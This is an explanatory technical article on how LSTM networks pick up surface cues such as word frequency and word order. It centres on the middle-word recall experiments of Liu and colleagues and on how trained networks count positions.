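# How LSTMs exploit linguistic attributes of their training data

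## What an LSTM is, and what counts as a surface cue

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an artificial neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and uses learned gates to control what it keeps in memory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and by the mid-2010s LSTMs were a standard tool for translation, parsing and text prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights on examples, without giving it a grammar, until its answers are mostly right. The network may have learned the rule that makes an answer right, or some regularity of the text that usually goes along with the right answer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, describe the dispute as whether LSTMs capture genuine structural properties of language or use opportunistic heuristics based on surface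 patterns.

### How the network reads

In a recurrent network, the result of reading one word feeds into the reading of the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a textbook chapter, give the simplest version:

    h_t = g(U h_(t-1) + W x_t)

Here x_t is the current word, represented as a list of numbers, and h_(t-1) is the internal state after the previous word. U and W are tables of learned weights, the same at every position, and g is a fixed function that keeps the result in range. Each number in h is a hidden unit, or neuron. In principle, the state after the tenth word depends on all ten words, because each state is computed partly from the previous one.

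In practice simple recurrent networks are bad at holding on to early words. They rewrite the whole state at every step, and during training the signal that connects a late mistake to an early word tends to shrink towards nothing. An LSTM has a second store, the cell state C, which it updates mostly by keeping and adding:

    C_t = f_t * C_(t-1) + i_t * c_t
    h_t = o_t * tanh(C_t)

The star means multiplication unit by unit. The three gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes at each word from that word and the previous h. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays; despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything and 0 erases it. The candidate c_t, a number between −1 and 1, is possible new content, and the input gate i sets how much of it goes into the cell. The function tanh then squeezes the cell's content to between −1 and 1, and the output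 gate o sets how much of the result the rest of the network can use at this step.

Lakretz and colleagues set out a scheme in which a single unit stores whether a subject is singular or plural. To illustrate with made-up values for "The keys to the cabinet", plural nouns might produce a candidate of 0.9 and singular nouns one of −0.9. At "keys", the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the cell holds 0.9. From "to" through "cabinet", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell still holds 0.9 even though the candidate at "cabinet" is −0.9. At "cabinet", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(0.9), about 0.72, which the output layer can use to favour "are" over "is".

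If the gates also let "cabinet" overwrite the cell, the unit ends at −0.9 and favours "is". Training alone therefore determines whether the same two equations carry the number of the subject or that of the most recent noun.

Reading in strict order is also a large part of why the leading language models no longer use LSTMs. Each step has to wait for the one before it, whereas a transformer, a design from 2017, processes all positions of a training text in parallel. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this wait and trained an adapted LSTM with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. Developers have also trained large hybrids, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, that mix recurrent layers with the transformer's attention layers. But in *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) see no consensus yet that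 the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

### Predicting the next word

Many of the LSTMs in this literature are language models. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as one that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "Thanks for all the", for example, it assigns a probability to "fish", to "help", and to every other word in the vocabulary. Training needs no labels because the text itself contains the next word. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "fish" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus.

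The model can lower this loss by learning any regularity that raises the probability it assigns to the true next word, whether or not that regularity involves grammar. Text contains many such regularities.

The crudest surface cue is word frequency. In a collection of 9,332 restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, "I" occurs 2,533 times, "lunch" 341 times and "Chinese" 158 times. Linguists call a distribution with a few very common words and many rare ones Zipfian. A model that gives common words higher probability, whatever the context, predicts better than one that treats all words as equally likely.

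The next surface cue is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "Water of" is a 2-gram (a bigram) and "water of Walden" is a 3-gram (a trigram). An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, using counts from a corpus. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so a bigram model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I".

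Regularities also hold between classes of words. A word's part of speech is its grammatical class. In "Janet will back the bill", the parts of speech are proper noun, modal verb, verb, determiner, noun. The same sequence can recur with different words. A verb usually follows "to", for example, and a model can use this pattern without representing what the sentence is about. A recurring sequence of parts of speech is called a syntactic template.

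Number agreement is the match in singular or plural form between two words, here a subject and its verb, as in "The key is on the table" and "The keys are on the table". It is a local pattern when the two words are adjacent, but other words can separate them. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, give an example that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". Ten words separate "building" from "is", so an n-gram model would need an n of at least 12 to include the subject, and a longer intervening phrase would require a larger n.

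Whether a verb is singular or plural depends on phrase structure rather than linear order. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun next to the verb is "cabinet", but the verb agrees with "keys", which is the main word, or head, of the phrase "the keys to the cabinet". "To the cabinet" is a smaller phrase inside that one. A learner that uses such phrases, rather than counting positions, to extend a pattern to new sentences shows what linguists call hierarchical generalization.

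### When a cue and a rule give the same answer

Suppose an experimenter trains a network to choose between "is" and "are", and assumes the task requires the rule "agree with the subject", which is called the intended rule. A surface cue is a property of the text that often goes with the right answer but does not determine it, such as whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. The table compares the intended rule with two rules based on surface cues, "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the first noun".

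| Words so far | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject (intended rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | are | is | is |
| In the cabinet the keys | are | is | are |

The first two rows don't help distinguish the columns, and most English sentences are like them, because sentences are often short and the verb often comes right after its subject. Linzen and colleagues trained networks on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and these networks still predicted the right number for the verb about 95 percent of the time. A score of 95 percent on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about subjects.

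In the third and fourth rows, the noun before the verb differs in number from the subject. Such a noun is called an attractor, and both LSTMs and people make more errors when one is present.

A network that predicts a verb's number from the nearest noun has learned a real regularity of its training data, and the rule gives the right answer on most of that data. Sentences with an attractor raise the loss and so move the weights towards the subject rule, but only weakly, because such sentences are uncommon in ordinary text. The subject rule is the one the experimenter intends, and the data distinguish it from the alternatives only to the extent that they contain sentences where the alternatives fail.

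A surface regularity can also help a network learn the rule. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, found that training on English text, with its patterns, helped LSTMs learn to recall the middle word of a sequence, which was the rule the task was meant to teach. This is a different finding from a network using a cue in place of the rule, though both are described as exploiting the data.

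### Four kinds of experiment

An LSTM that correctly predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" might be making the verb agree with its subject, matching it to the first noun, or favoring "are" because it is a common word. Researchers have narrowed down these explanations in four ways.

Researchers can change the training data and keep the test fixed. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on English, on shuffled English and on random words, and gave every version the same test. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, compares training on purpose-built data to animal studies in which researchers control the environment an animal grows up in. If only the training text differs, a clear and repeatable gap in test scores must come from the text. The gap does not show how the text had its effect, or what the network is doing when it succeeds. Changing one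 property of language alone is also very hard. Shuffling the words in a corpus preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar, meaning and common phrases together, so any of these could cause the difference in scores.

Another approach is to leave the training unchanged and test the model on sentences where the cue and the rule disagree, like those in the lower rows of the table. Tests of language models usually compare two probabilities, for example by checking whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Millière describes an example from Lee and Schuster (2022), who tested GPT-2, a transformer language model from OpenAI, on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on sentences like "The boy persuaded the girl to behave herself", where the pronoun refers to the nearest noun. It did no better than chance on sentences like "The boy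 promised the girl to behave himself", where the pronoun refers to the noun further back. Testing only one of these sentence types would have given a misleading picture of what the model could do.

Passing such a test is evidence only that the network doesn't rely on the particular cue the sentences were built to defeat. For example, a network that always makes the verb agree with the first noun will get "The keys to the cabinet" right every time, and only something like "In the cabinet the keys" would show that it uses this cue. Failure is also ambiguous, because the network may never have learned the rule, or may have learned it but lost track of the subject over a long stretch of words. Intermediate scores are the most common and the hardest to interpret, since a network can use the rule and the cue at once.

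Sometimes it is easier to remove a cue from the test than to set it against the rule. Meaning is the standard example. Keys are more likely than cabinets to be "on the table", so a network might choose its verb from which words tend to occur together. Experimenters remove this cue by swapping the content words for others of the same class and form, which produces a grammatical but meaningless "nonce" sentence such as "The storms to the spoon are on the uncle". Such sentences follow the model of Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957. If accuracy holds up, the network did not need the removed cue. But the swap leaves other cues in place, and in this example the nearest noun is still singular and the first noun still plural. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a nonce sentence is unlike anything in the training text, and the network may fail because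 the sentence is strange rather than because the cue is missing.

All of this looks only at the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its internal state, but their conclusions depend heavily on the method. In a probing study, they train a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as the number of the subject, from the values of the hidden units. Success shows that the hidden units contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière cites work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who erased properties such as part of speech from a model's internal state and found that a property a probe detects easily does not always have much effect on the model's predictions. A powerful probe can also learn to infer the property from other information in the hidden units. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same probe on shuffled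 labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is not evidence that the network represents the property.

Ablation comes closer to showing cause and effect. The experimenter fixes a unit at zero and checks which abilities the network loses. Lakretz and colleagues did this to each of the 1,300 hidden units in an LSTM language model, one at a time, and repeated their agreement tests after each. If accuracy collapses when a unit is fixed at zero, the network was relying on that unit. To find out whether the unit served the subject rule or a surface cue, the experimenter has to test the damaged network on sentences where the rule and the cue predict different verb forms. A null result is weaker evidence than a collapse, because when many units contribute to the same ability, removing any one of them may change nothing.

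## Recalling the middle word: what the training text changed

Liu and colleagues asked whether the patterns of language affect what an LSTM can learn even when the task has nothing to do with language. They trained a network to read a sequence of words and then name the middle one. For "join the board as a", the answer is "board". This rule doesn't depend on grammar or meaning, and the task would work just as well with digits or punctuation marks. The researchers could therefore change the kind of training text without changing the rule.

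All training and test inputs in a run have the same length. The lengths were 10, 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 300 words. With 300 words the answer is always word 151, so the network only has to pick out that position and doesn't need a general notion of "middle".

Recalling the last word of the sequence would have been too easy. An LSTM that keeps its forget gate at 0 and its input gate at 1 always holds the newest word, so it can output the last word without retaining anything earlier. To output the middle word, it has to skip the first half of the input, store one word, and keep later words from overwriting it. Other positions gave similar results.

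### One network, six training texts

The network has a single LSTM layer with 50, 100 or 200 hidden units. It represents each of the 10,000 words in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It uses the same embeddings at the output, where it scores each word by how well its embedding matches the final hidden state. Training normally adjusts embeddings, but Liu and colleagues set them at random and froze them, so training could change only the LSTM's own weights. Otherwise the network might have gained an advantage by moving the embeddings of common words to convenient places, and a good score would have been weaker evidence about memory.

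The text came from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English. The table shows how the experimenters made each training set, using the corpus's opening words, "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board as", as an example. Punctuation marks count as words. The last column gives the longest input on which a network with 50 units learned the task.

| Training set | How it is made | Example | Longest input learned |
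|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | pick every word at random, all equally likely | pilots or sign corp. | 10 |
| unigram | shuffle all the words of the corpus | the , board Vinken old | 20 |
| 5gram | cut the corpus into 5-word chunks and shuffle the chunks | old , will join the / Pierre Vinken , 61 years | 40 |
| 10gram | the same with 10-word chunks | | 40 |
| 50gram | the same with 50-word chunks | | 60 |
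| language | leave the corpus in order | Pierre Vinken , 61 years old | 160 |

The uniform set keeps only the vocabulary of English. The unigram set also keeps the word frequencies, but not the word order. The chunked sets keep word order within each chunk, so four out of five neighbouring pairs of words in 5gram text were also neighbours in the original text, compared with nine out of ten in 10gram text and 49 out of 50 in 50gram text. After shuffling, the experimenters cut each text into sequences of the length they needed, so an input can span more than one chunk.

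### A test on the hundred rarest words

For the shared test, the experimenters drew every word, with equal probability, from the 100 rarest in the vocabulary.

Knowing which words are frequent does not help a network on this test. If 10,000 words follow an ideal Zipf law, in which the frequency of the word of rank k is proportional to 1/k, the most common word makes up about 10 percent of the text and the 100 rarest words together make up about 0.1 percent. A network that always answers with the most common word would be right about 10 percent of the time on such text and never on the test. Even a network that is right 99.9 percent of the time on such text could miss every test item. Word order does not help either, because the words in the test sequences are in no meaningful order.

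The networks trained on uniform data did worst. If anything, the test favours them, since they have seen the rare words as often as any others.

### What 50 units learned, and what more units changed

In every setting, the network's accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect up to some input length, then fell rapidly. On uniform data, the 50-unit network handled inputs of up to 10 words. On longer inputs, its accuracy was about 0.01 percent, the same as guessing at random among 10,000 words.

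The unigram network handled 20 words, and its accuracy on longer inputs fell to 0. (The apparent 0.6 in some text copies of the paper is a zero followed by the mark for footnote 6.) In that footnote, Liu and colleagues report that the failed networks were predicting the most frequent words in the corpus instead of applying the rule. Those words are never correct on this test, so the networks did worse than guessing.

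Larger networks trained on the same shuffled text did learn the rule. With 100 units, the network trained on ordinary language had perfect recall at 300 words, the longest input in the study. The other training sets required more units, but with enough units, every network except those trained on uniform data had perfect recall at every length. On uniform data, networks with 100 or 200 units did no better than those with 50, and the experimenters saw no improvement at 400 or 800 either.

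Unigram text was enough for perfect recall, so skewed word frequency was sufficient, and the experiment doesn't show that a network needs grammar to learn this task. The paper's title refers to "linguistic attributes", but many other kinds of data also have skewed frequencies, the attribute that separated success from failure.

Word order made the task easier, since networks trained on ordered text needed fewer units. But the gains don't seem to come mainly from grammar. A 50-word chunk is longer than most sentences, so 50gram text keeps nearly all the grammar of the original. Yet the 50-unit network trained on it reached only 60 words, against 160 for the one trained on the untouched corpus. The two texts differ only in one neighbouring pair of words in fifty and in whatever connects passages more than 50 words apart, such as a company's name that recurs through an article. Among the chunked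 sets, going from 5-word to 10-word chunks made no measurable difference, and the paper concludes that longer chunks do not help significantly. Either long-range repetition matters a good deal here or the exact lengths are noisy. The experiment can't show which, because each length comes from the best of three runs.

### Why would common words help a network find the middle?

Liu and colleagues divide the network's problem into two parts: finding out what the task is and adjusting its weights to do it. They suggest that a network trained on uniform data never gets past the first part, which would explain why extra units do not help it. In their account, language offers rough ways to lower the loss before the network has found the rule, such as counting frequent words or phrases, while uniform data offer only true memorization.

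Simple arithmetic, again not in the paper, gives an estimate of the head start. On uniform data, a network that ignores its input can do no better than give each word a probability of 1/10,000. Its loss is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Under the ideal Zipf law, a network that gives each word a probability equal to its frequency also ignores its input, but its average loss is about 6.6 nats, which is 2.6 lower. On the test, the same strategy is a handicap. A word near the bottom of the frequency list gets a probability of about 1 in 98,000, for a loss of about 11.5 nats, which is worse than the 9.2 from giving every word equal probability.

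But this explanation is incomplete, because a network can learn which words are common from the answers alone, without learning to look at position 151. The 50-unit unigram networks learned to guess common words and then stopped improving. For the hypothesis to hold, skewed frequencies must also make it easier to move from guessing common words to recalling them.

Zipfian word frequencies plausibly make the task easier to learn. Suppose a network has learned to carry only the 100 most common words from the middle of the sequence to the end. Under Zipf's law, those words are the answer 53 percent of the time, so this partial skill immediately improves accuracy. On uniform data, any 100 words are the answer only 1 percent of the time, so the same skill barely improves it.

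The claim that uniform data offer only one path is a little too strong, though. A network that remembered all 20 words of an input, but not which was in the middle, could assign them equal probability and reach a loss of about 3.0 nats, compared with 9.2 for a network that remembered none of them. This is also an approximate path, but a very difficult one, since remembering 20 words at once is harder than remembering the right one.

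### Two curves that meet

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from measuring a network's accuracy during training. Liu and colleagues trained a 100-unit network on ordinary language with 300-word inputs. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured its accuracy on two sets. The validation set was the same kind of text as the training data, so it was full of common words. The test set was the usual one of rare words.

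Validation accuracy rose before test accuracy. The network did well on ordinary text while it still did poorly on rare words, so it must have been relying on something the test sequences lacked. Near epoch 35, validation accuracy dipped from perfect to around 95 percent. From epoch 37 on, validation and test accuracy moved together.

In the paper's interpretation, the network changes strategy during training. It first exploits regularities in the text, then moves to true memorization, possibly prompted by examples in which the answer is an uncommon word. Validation accuracy drops briefly as the network abandons the old method. Once it has learned the rule, any further change affects common and rare words alike.

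The gap between the curves and their later agreement are good evidence that the network used a cue early on and ended with the rule. The dip is weaker evidence because it happened once in one run, and validation curves can dip for mundane reasons, such as an update that was too large. The curves also don't show that the early cue caused the later success. A network might pick up word frequencies first because they are easy to learn, and learn to recall the middle word for some other reason. Testing the explanation would require interfering with the early stage, for example by removing the frequency cue halfway through training. The paper calls the question open.

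The experimenters trained each network from three random starting points and tested only the one with the highest validation accuracy. That suits their question of whether an LSTM can learn the task at all, but the resulting lengths are best cases and don't show how often training works. The experiments also used only one corpus of real text and only single-layer LSTMs. Some of the hidden units in these networks count the words, which is how the networks keep track of their position.

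### Repetition and the plateau

A later theory supplies the missing step from frequency to position, though for a different kind of network. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that closely resembles recalling one word. The input is a sequence of T items, each a list of d random numbers. The answer depends on only one item, always at the same position, and the model has to learn which position matters and how to turn the item there into the answer. It chooses positions using attention, the mechanism in transformers, which here gives each position a share of the total weight.

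At the start every position gets the same share, 1/T, and each half of the problem slows the other. The model learns the conversion slowly because the relevant item is only a small part of the average. Until the conversion is partly right, no position looks better than any other, so the model can't learn where to look. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time, which the paper calls a plateau, and then drops sharply. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, so it increases with longer inputs and richer items.

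Repetition shortens it. Suppose that with probability p the relevant item is always the same special one, much as the middle word of an English passage is often "the". The plateau then becomes shorter by a factor of

    √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 100 and p = 0.1, roughly the share of the most common word under Zipf's law, the factor is about 1.3. With p = 0.5, it is about 5. The model learns to convert the special item first, which is enough to show which position matters. It then attends more to that position and so learns the other items faster. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter even when they measured the loss on data without the repetition. This test corresponds to training on English and testing on rare words.

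An LSTM might similarly learn to store "the" at position 151 and keep it to the end, then use the same gate timing for every other word. This is a conjecture. The theory doesn't cover gates, and an LSTM has to carry the word through 149 more steps, whereas attention can reach any position in one.

The theory also covers repetition within a single input. If the relevant item appears B times at fixed positions, the plateau is B times shorter. Real text has similar repetition, such as a name that recurs in an article, and shuffling the whole corpus scatters the repeats. That would fit the large difference between the 50gram and language sets, although repeats in real text do not fall at fixed positions.

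Zucchet and colleagues also trained small transformers to find a given item's partner in a list of pairs. Tests on data without repetition showed that the networks learned the task up to four times faster if their training inputs had repeated the relevant item, and up to twice as fast if some items were more common across the training set. Too much repetition hurt learning, because the network could adopt a strategy such as choosing the most frequent partner. With the most repetitive training sets, test accuracy began to rise only late in training. The 50-unit unigram networks that answered with common words seem to have learned a similar strategy.

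The plateau also raises a doubt about the uniform result. Liu's team started training with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.001 and halved it whenever the validation loss had not improved for three epochs in a row. If the loss on uniform data was flat from the beginning, ten halvings in the first 30 epochs would have cut the rate to about 0.000001. The network, whatever its size, would then have barely changed over the remaining 210 epochs it was allowed. The paper has no loss curve for uniform data, so this is only a possibility, but it would mean that the schedule caused part of the apparent inability to learn.

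### When skewed data help, and when they do not

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented biographies that gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall, then plateaued, and only then learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared when the researchers replaced attention with recurrent blocks, which brings the result closer to LSTMs.

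The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The frequency of the person of rank k was proportional to 1/k^α, so α = 0 is uniform and α = 1 is Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. Above that range, the models probably overfitted to the few people they saw most. After the plateau, the uniform distribution had the advantage, because it gives rare people the most exposure and the models learned those people last. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave the best results. A similar schedule would directly test the middle-word hypothesis. An LSTM would train on shuffled English and then on uniform words, to see whether it keeps learning at lengths where uniform data alone fail.

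Mathematicians have proved related results about simpler functions. One such function, a parity function, takes a row of switches, each set to +1 or −1, and returns the product of three of them. If every switch is +1 half the time, no single switch is correlated with the product, so a network that learns by small adjustments has no indication of which three matter. If every switch is +1 three-quarters of the time, each relevant switch has a covariance of about 0.19 with the product, while every other switch still has a covariance of 0 (this is arithmetic from the definition). *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) states that parity can be extremely difficult to learn from uniform inputs and is much easier to learn from biased ones. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia,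 Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved more generally that, after a random shift away from uniform inputs, a two-layer network can learn any function of a few switches from about d² examples, where d is the total number of switches.

The analogy between parity and recalling the middle word is loose. When the words are uniformly distributed, the middle word alone still determines the answer, so the task has a correlation from the start that parity lacks. Still, the proofs show that a network can fail on uniform data because of the data, even when the same network easily learns the same rule from other inputs.

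They also make it risky to conclude much from a flat result. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the loss on power-law data falls steadily as models grow, and the proposed reason is that a model can learn items in order of frequency. With uniform data, the loss stays nearly flat up to a critical model size and then drops sharply. The LSTMs trained on uniform words did not improve between 50 and 800 units, but if their curve has the same shape, they could still succeed at some larger size.

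Whether skew helps also depends on the task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built by layers of rules. For classification, giving the rules Zipfian frequencies turns a sudden drop in error into a gradual one. For next-word prediction, Zipfian frequencies leave the eventual rate of improvement unchanged. The middle-word task is classification, since each input has one label, so its results may not carry over to language models.

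Word frequency greatly helped an LSTM learn to recall a word, but one experiment suggests that it hardly helps an LSTM learn a language. For *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained LSTMs on random words with either uniform or Zipfian frequencies, fine-tuned the word embeddings, and then measured how well the LSTMs predicted Spanish. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), was 513.66 after uniform training and 493.15 after Zipfian training. The difference was statistically significant over five runs, but it is only about 0.04 nats per word, and both scores are very poor.

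### Beyond word frequency

Word order matters much more for predicting text, and recent experiments separate its effects better than shuffling chunks can. Random shuffling destroys information, so it makes a text less predictable overall as well as locally. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, avoided this by reordering every sentence of a given length in the same way, for instance by reversing it or moving the even-numbered words to the front. Anyone who knows the scheme can undo it, so the total uncertainty of the language stays the same, but its m-local entropy changes. This is the average uncertainty about the next word for a reader who sees only the m − 1 words before it.

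Both LSTMs and transformers learned a language less well when its local entropy was higher. This also held for randomly generated artificial languages, so the result doesn't depend on English or on particular ways of reordering it. It agrees with the 2018 results for short chunks, where 5-word chunks took a 50-unit network from 20 words to 40. But local entropy can't easily explain the jump from 60 words with 50gram text to 160 with the original, because the two texts have almost the same local entropy over short windows.

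In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) varied a separate property, how far the dependencies reach. They generated synthetic text from a model with separate settings for how many preceding words it uses and how much detail it can represent. They then trained transformers on one text, continued the training on another, and measured how far the final loss was from the best possible. The gap depended mostly on the second text. It was larger when that text was less predictable and, at similar predictability, when its correlations reached further. Starting on text that was too simple also increased the gap, unless the second text was simple too.

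Das and colleagues also found that the best learning rate shifts steadily with the complexity of the data. The 2018 study used an initial learning rate of 0.001 and reports no separate tuning for each training set, so some of the differences it found between texts may reflect how well that rate suited each one.

Long-range correlations made text harder for transformers to predict, while the LSTM trained on text with its long-range order intact recalled the middle word best. These results are compatible because a language model has to learn the correlations to predict well, whereas a network doing the recall task has already read the answer and can use them as optional hints.

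## Recalling the middle word: how the network counts

To store word 151 of a 300-word input, a network has to detect when that word arrives. Liu and colleagues tested whether the 100-unit network trained on ordinary English does this by counting. They fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each unit's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to estimate how many words the network had read so far.

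The estimate from the whole cell state had an R² of 0.998 on the rare-word test inputs. R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the estimate accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. Estimates from unit 77 alone and unit 61 alone reached 0.919 and 0.901. On one randomly chosen input that the network answered correctly, the activations of both units rose in a straight line up to the target word and then fell to nearly zero.

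Over 300 positions, an R² of 0.998 still leaves a typical error of about four words, which is too coarse to single out word 151. The network may get the missing precision from units that change abruptly or along a curve, which a linear regression uses poorly. A unit that climbs steadily to word 151 and then stays at zero would have an R² of only about 0.2 over all 300 words, so the single-unit figures of 0.919 and 0.901 can't describe whole inputs and probably cover only the climb.

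### A counter built by hand

The following simplified example shows how counting can control storage. The trained network's weights are certainly messier. Each input has ten words, so the target is the sixth (for an even length n, the task defines the middle as word n/2 + 1). One cell is the counter and the rest are storing cells. The gates at each word depend on the counter's value after the previous word.

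While the counter is below 0.5, its forget and input gates are both 1 and its candidate is 0.1, so it gains 0.1 with every word. The storing cells have a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0, so their contents don't change. When the counter reaches 0.5, all four gates flip for one step. The storing cells replace their contents with the next word, and the counter resets to zero.

| Word read | Counter before | Storing cells' forget gate | Storing cells' input gate | Counter after | Stored word |
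|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | none |
| Vinken | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | none |
| , | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | none |
| 61 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | none |
| years | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| old | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | old |
| , | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | old |
| will | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | old |
| join | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | old |
| the | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | old |

The counter restarts at the seventh word but reaches only 0.4 by the end, so the storing cells never reopen. In the trained network, however, the counting units seem to stay near zero. One more cell could keep them there by switching on when the word is stored and blocking the counter from then on.

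Clearing the counter plausibly keeps it from interfering with the network's prediction. The counting units are part of the final hidden state, which the network matches against each word's embedding. If a counting unit ended on a large value, it would raise the scores of some words and lower those of others, regardless of which word was stored.

The counter also has to move in small steps, because the gates receive the cell's value only after tanh has squeezed it. If the cell gained 1 per word, tanh would return almost exactly 1 after both 149 and 150 words. For word 151, the best step is about 0.005, and even then the values that reach the gates after 149 and 150 words differ by only about 0.003, compared with 0.08 in the ten-word example. To flip on such a small difference, a gate needs very large weights or several counting units whose differences add up. That may be why more than one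 unit counts, and why the network needed more units to learn long inputs.

### Other evidence that LSTMs count

Liu and colleagues took their regression method from Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret, who found counting units in translation networks in 2016. In those networks, one LSTM reads a sentence and another writes the translation, and a counter that goes up and down gives the translation its proper length. But sentence length correlates with many other properties of a sentence. The middle-word task separates counting from those properties and tests it on random rare words.

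In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed that an LSTM cell can count, hold its value and reset using the gate settings from the ten-word example. Nothing limits how high the cell can count.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, can't do this because one gate z controls both keeping and adding:

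    h_t = z_t * h_(t-1) + (1 - z_t) * c_t

A GRU's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. To add anything, the GRU has to discard part of what it already stores.

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A counter can do this by going up at each a, down at each b, and checking for zero at the end. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to 256 of each letter, and one of its cells could be seen counting. Beyond that its count drifted, because its gates were close to 0 or 1 but not exactly 0 or 1. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the error eventually amounts to a whole letter. The GRU made mistakes even within its training range, accepting strings with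 one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87 percent.

Finding word 151 requires a different kind of counting, in which the network compares its count with a fixed number instead of with zero and never has to count past 300. The GRU is at much less of a disadvantage here. If a GRU unit covers 1/150 of the remaining distance to 1 at each word, its values after 149 and 150 words differ by about 0.0025, close to the LSTM's 0.003. A GRU might therefore learn the task too, but it would have to hold its gate steady at about 0.993. Weiss and colleagues argue that such in-between gate values are hard to find and maintain. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the two architectures as future work.

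Some newer recurrent models use tied gates again. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Subquadratic Architectures* that Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent model, ties its input and forget gates. They report that xLSTM, an extended LSTM, can count well beyond its training length, and they attribute this to its more flexible gating. Hochreiter is a co-author and works with several of the others at the company NXAI, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

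### Does the counter control the storage?

The regression establishes a correlation, but any quantity that changes gradually as the network reads will correlate with the number of words read, whether or not the storing gates depend on it. Liu and colleagues do not report ablating units 77 and 61, or running the same regression on a network that failed the task. If the cell state of a failed network predicted position equally well, counting could not explain why some networks succeed and others fail.

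The sudden fall at the target is better evidence, since we wouldn't expect a gradual drift to stop at word 151. But storing the word could cause the fall, rather than the fall triggering the storage.

Fixing the two counting units at zero would show whether recall depends on them, but shifting their values would be more informative. An experimenter could raise the values at some point in the first half of the input by the amount they normally gain over five words. If the count controls storage, the network should then store and output word 146, five places before the middle word.

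### The middle, or word 151?

Every input had the same length, so "copy the middle word", "copy word 151" and "copy the word 149 places before the last" always gave the same answer. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe the task as recalling the word a fixed number of steps back in a fixed-length input, so they don't claim that the network has a general notion of the middle.

Testing the trained network on 200-word inputs would distinguish the three rules. The middle would be word 101, the fixed position would still be word 151, and the word 149 places before the last would be word 51. A network that counts to a fixed position and then stores the word there should return word 151. On 100-word inputs, it would never reach that position, so it would have no stored word to return.

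A real middle rule would also need far more memory than the fixed-position rule. Suppose an LSTM has read 300 words and has no information about where the input will end. If the input stops there, the answer is word 151. If two more words follow, it is word 152, and if 298 more follow, it is word 300. Any of the 150 words from 151 to 300 could still be the answer, so the network has to store them all. Each word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so storing 150 of them takes about 2,000 bits. The fixed-position rule takes about 8 bits for the count and 13 for a single word.

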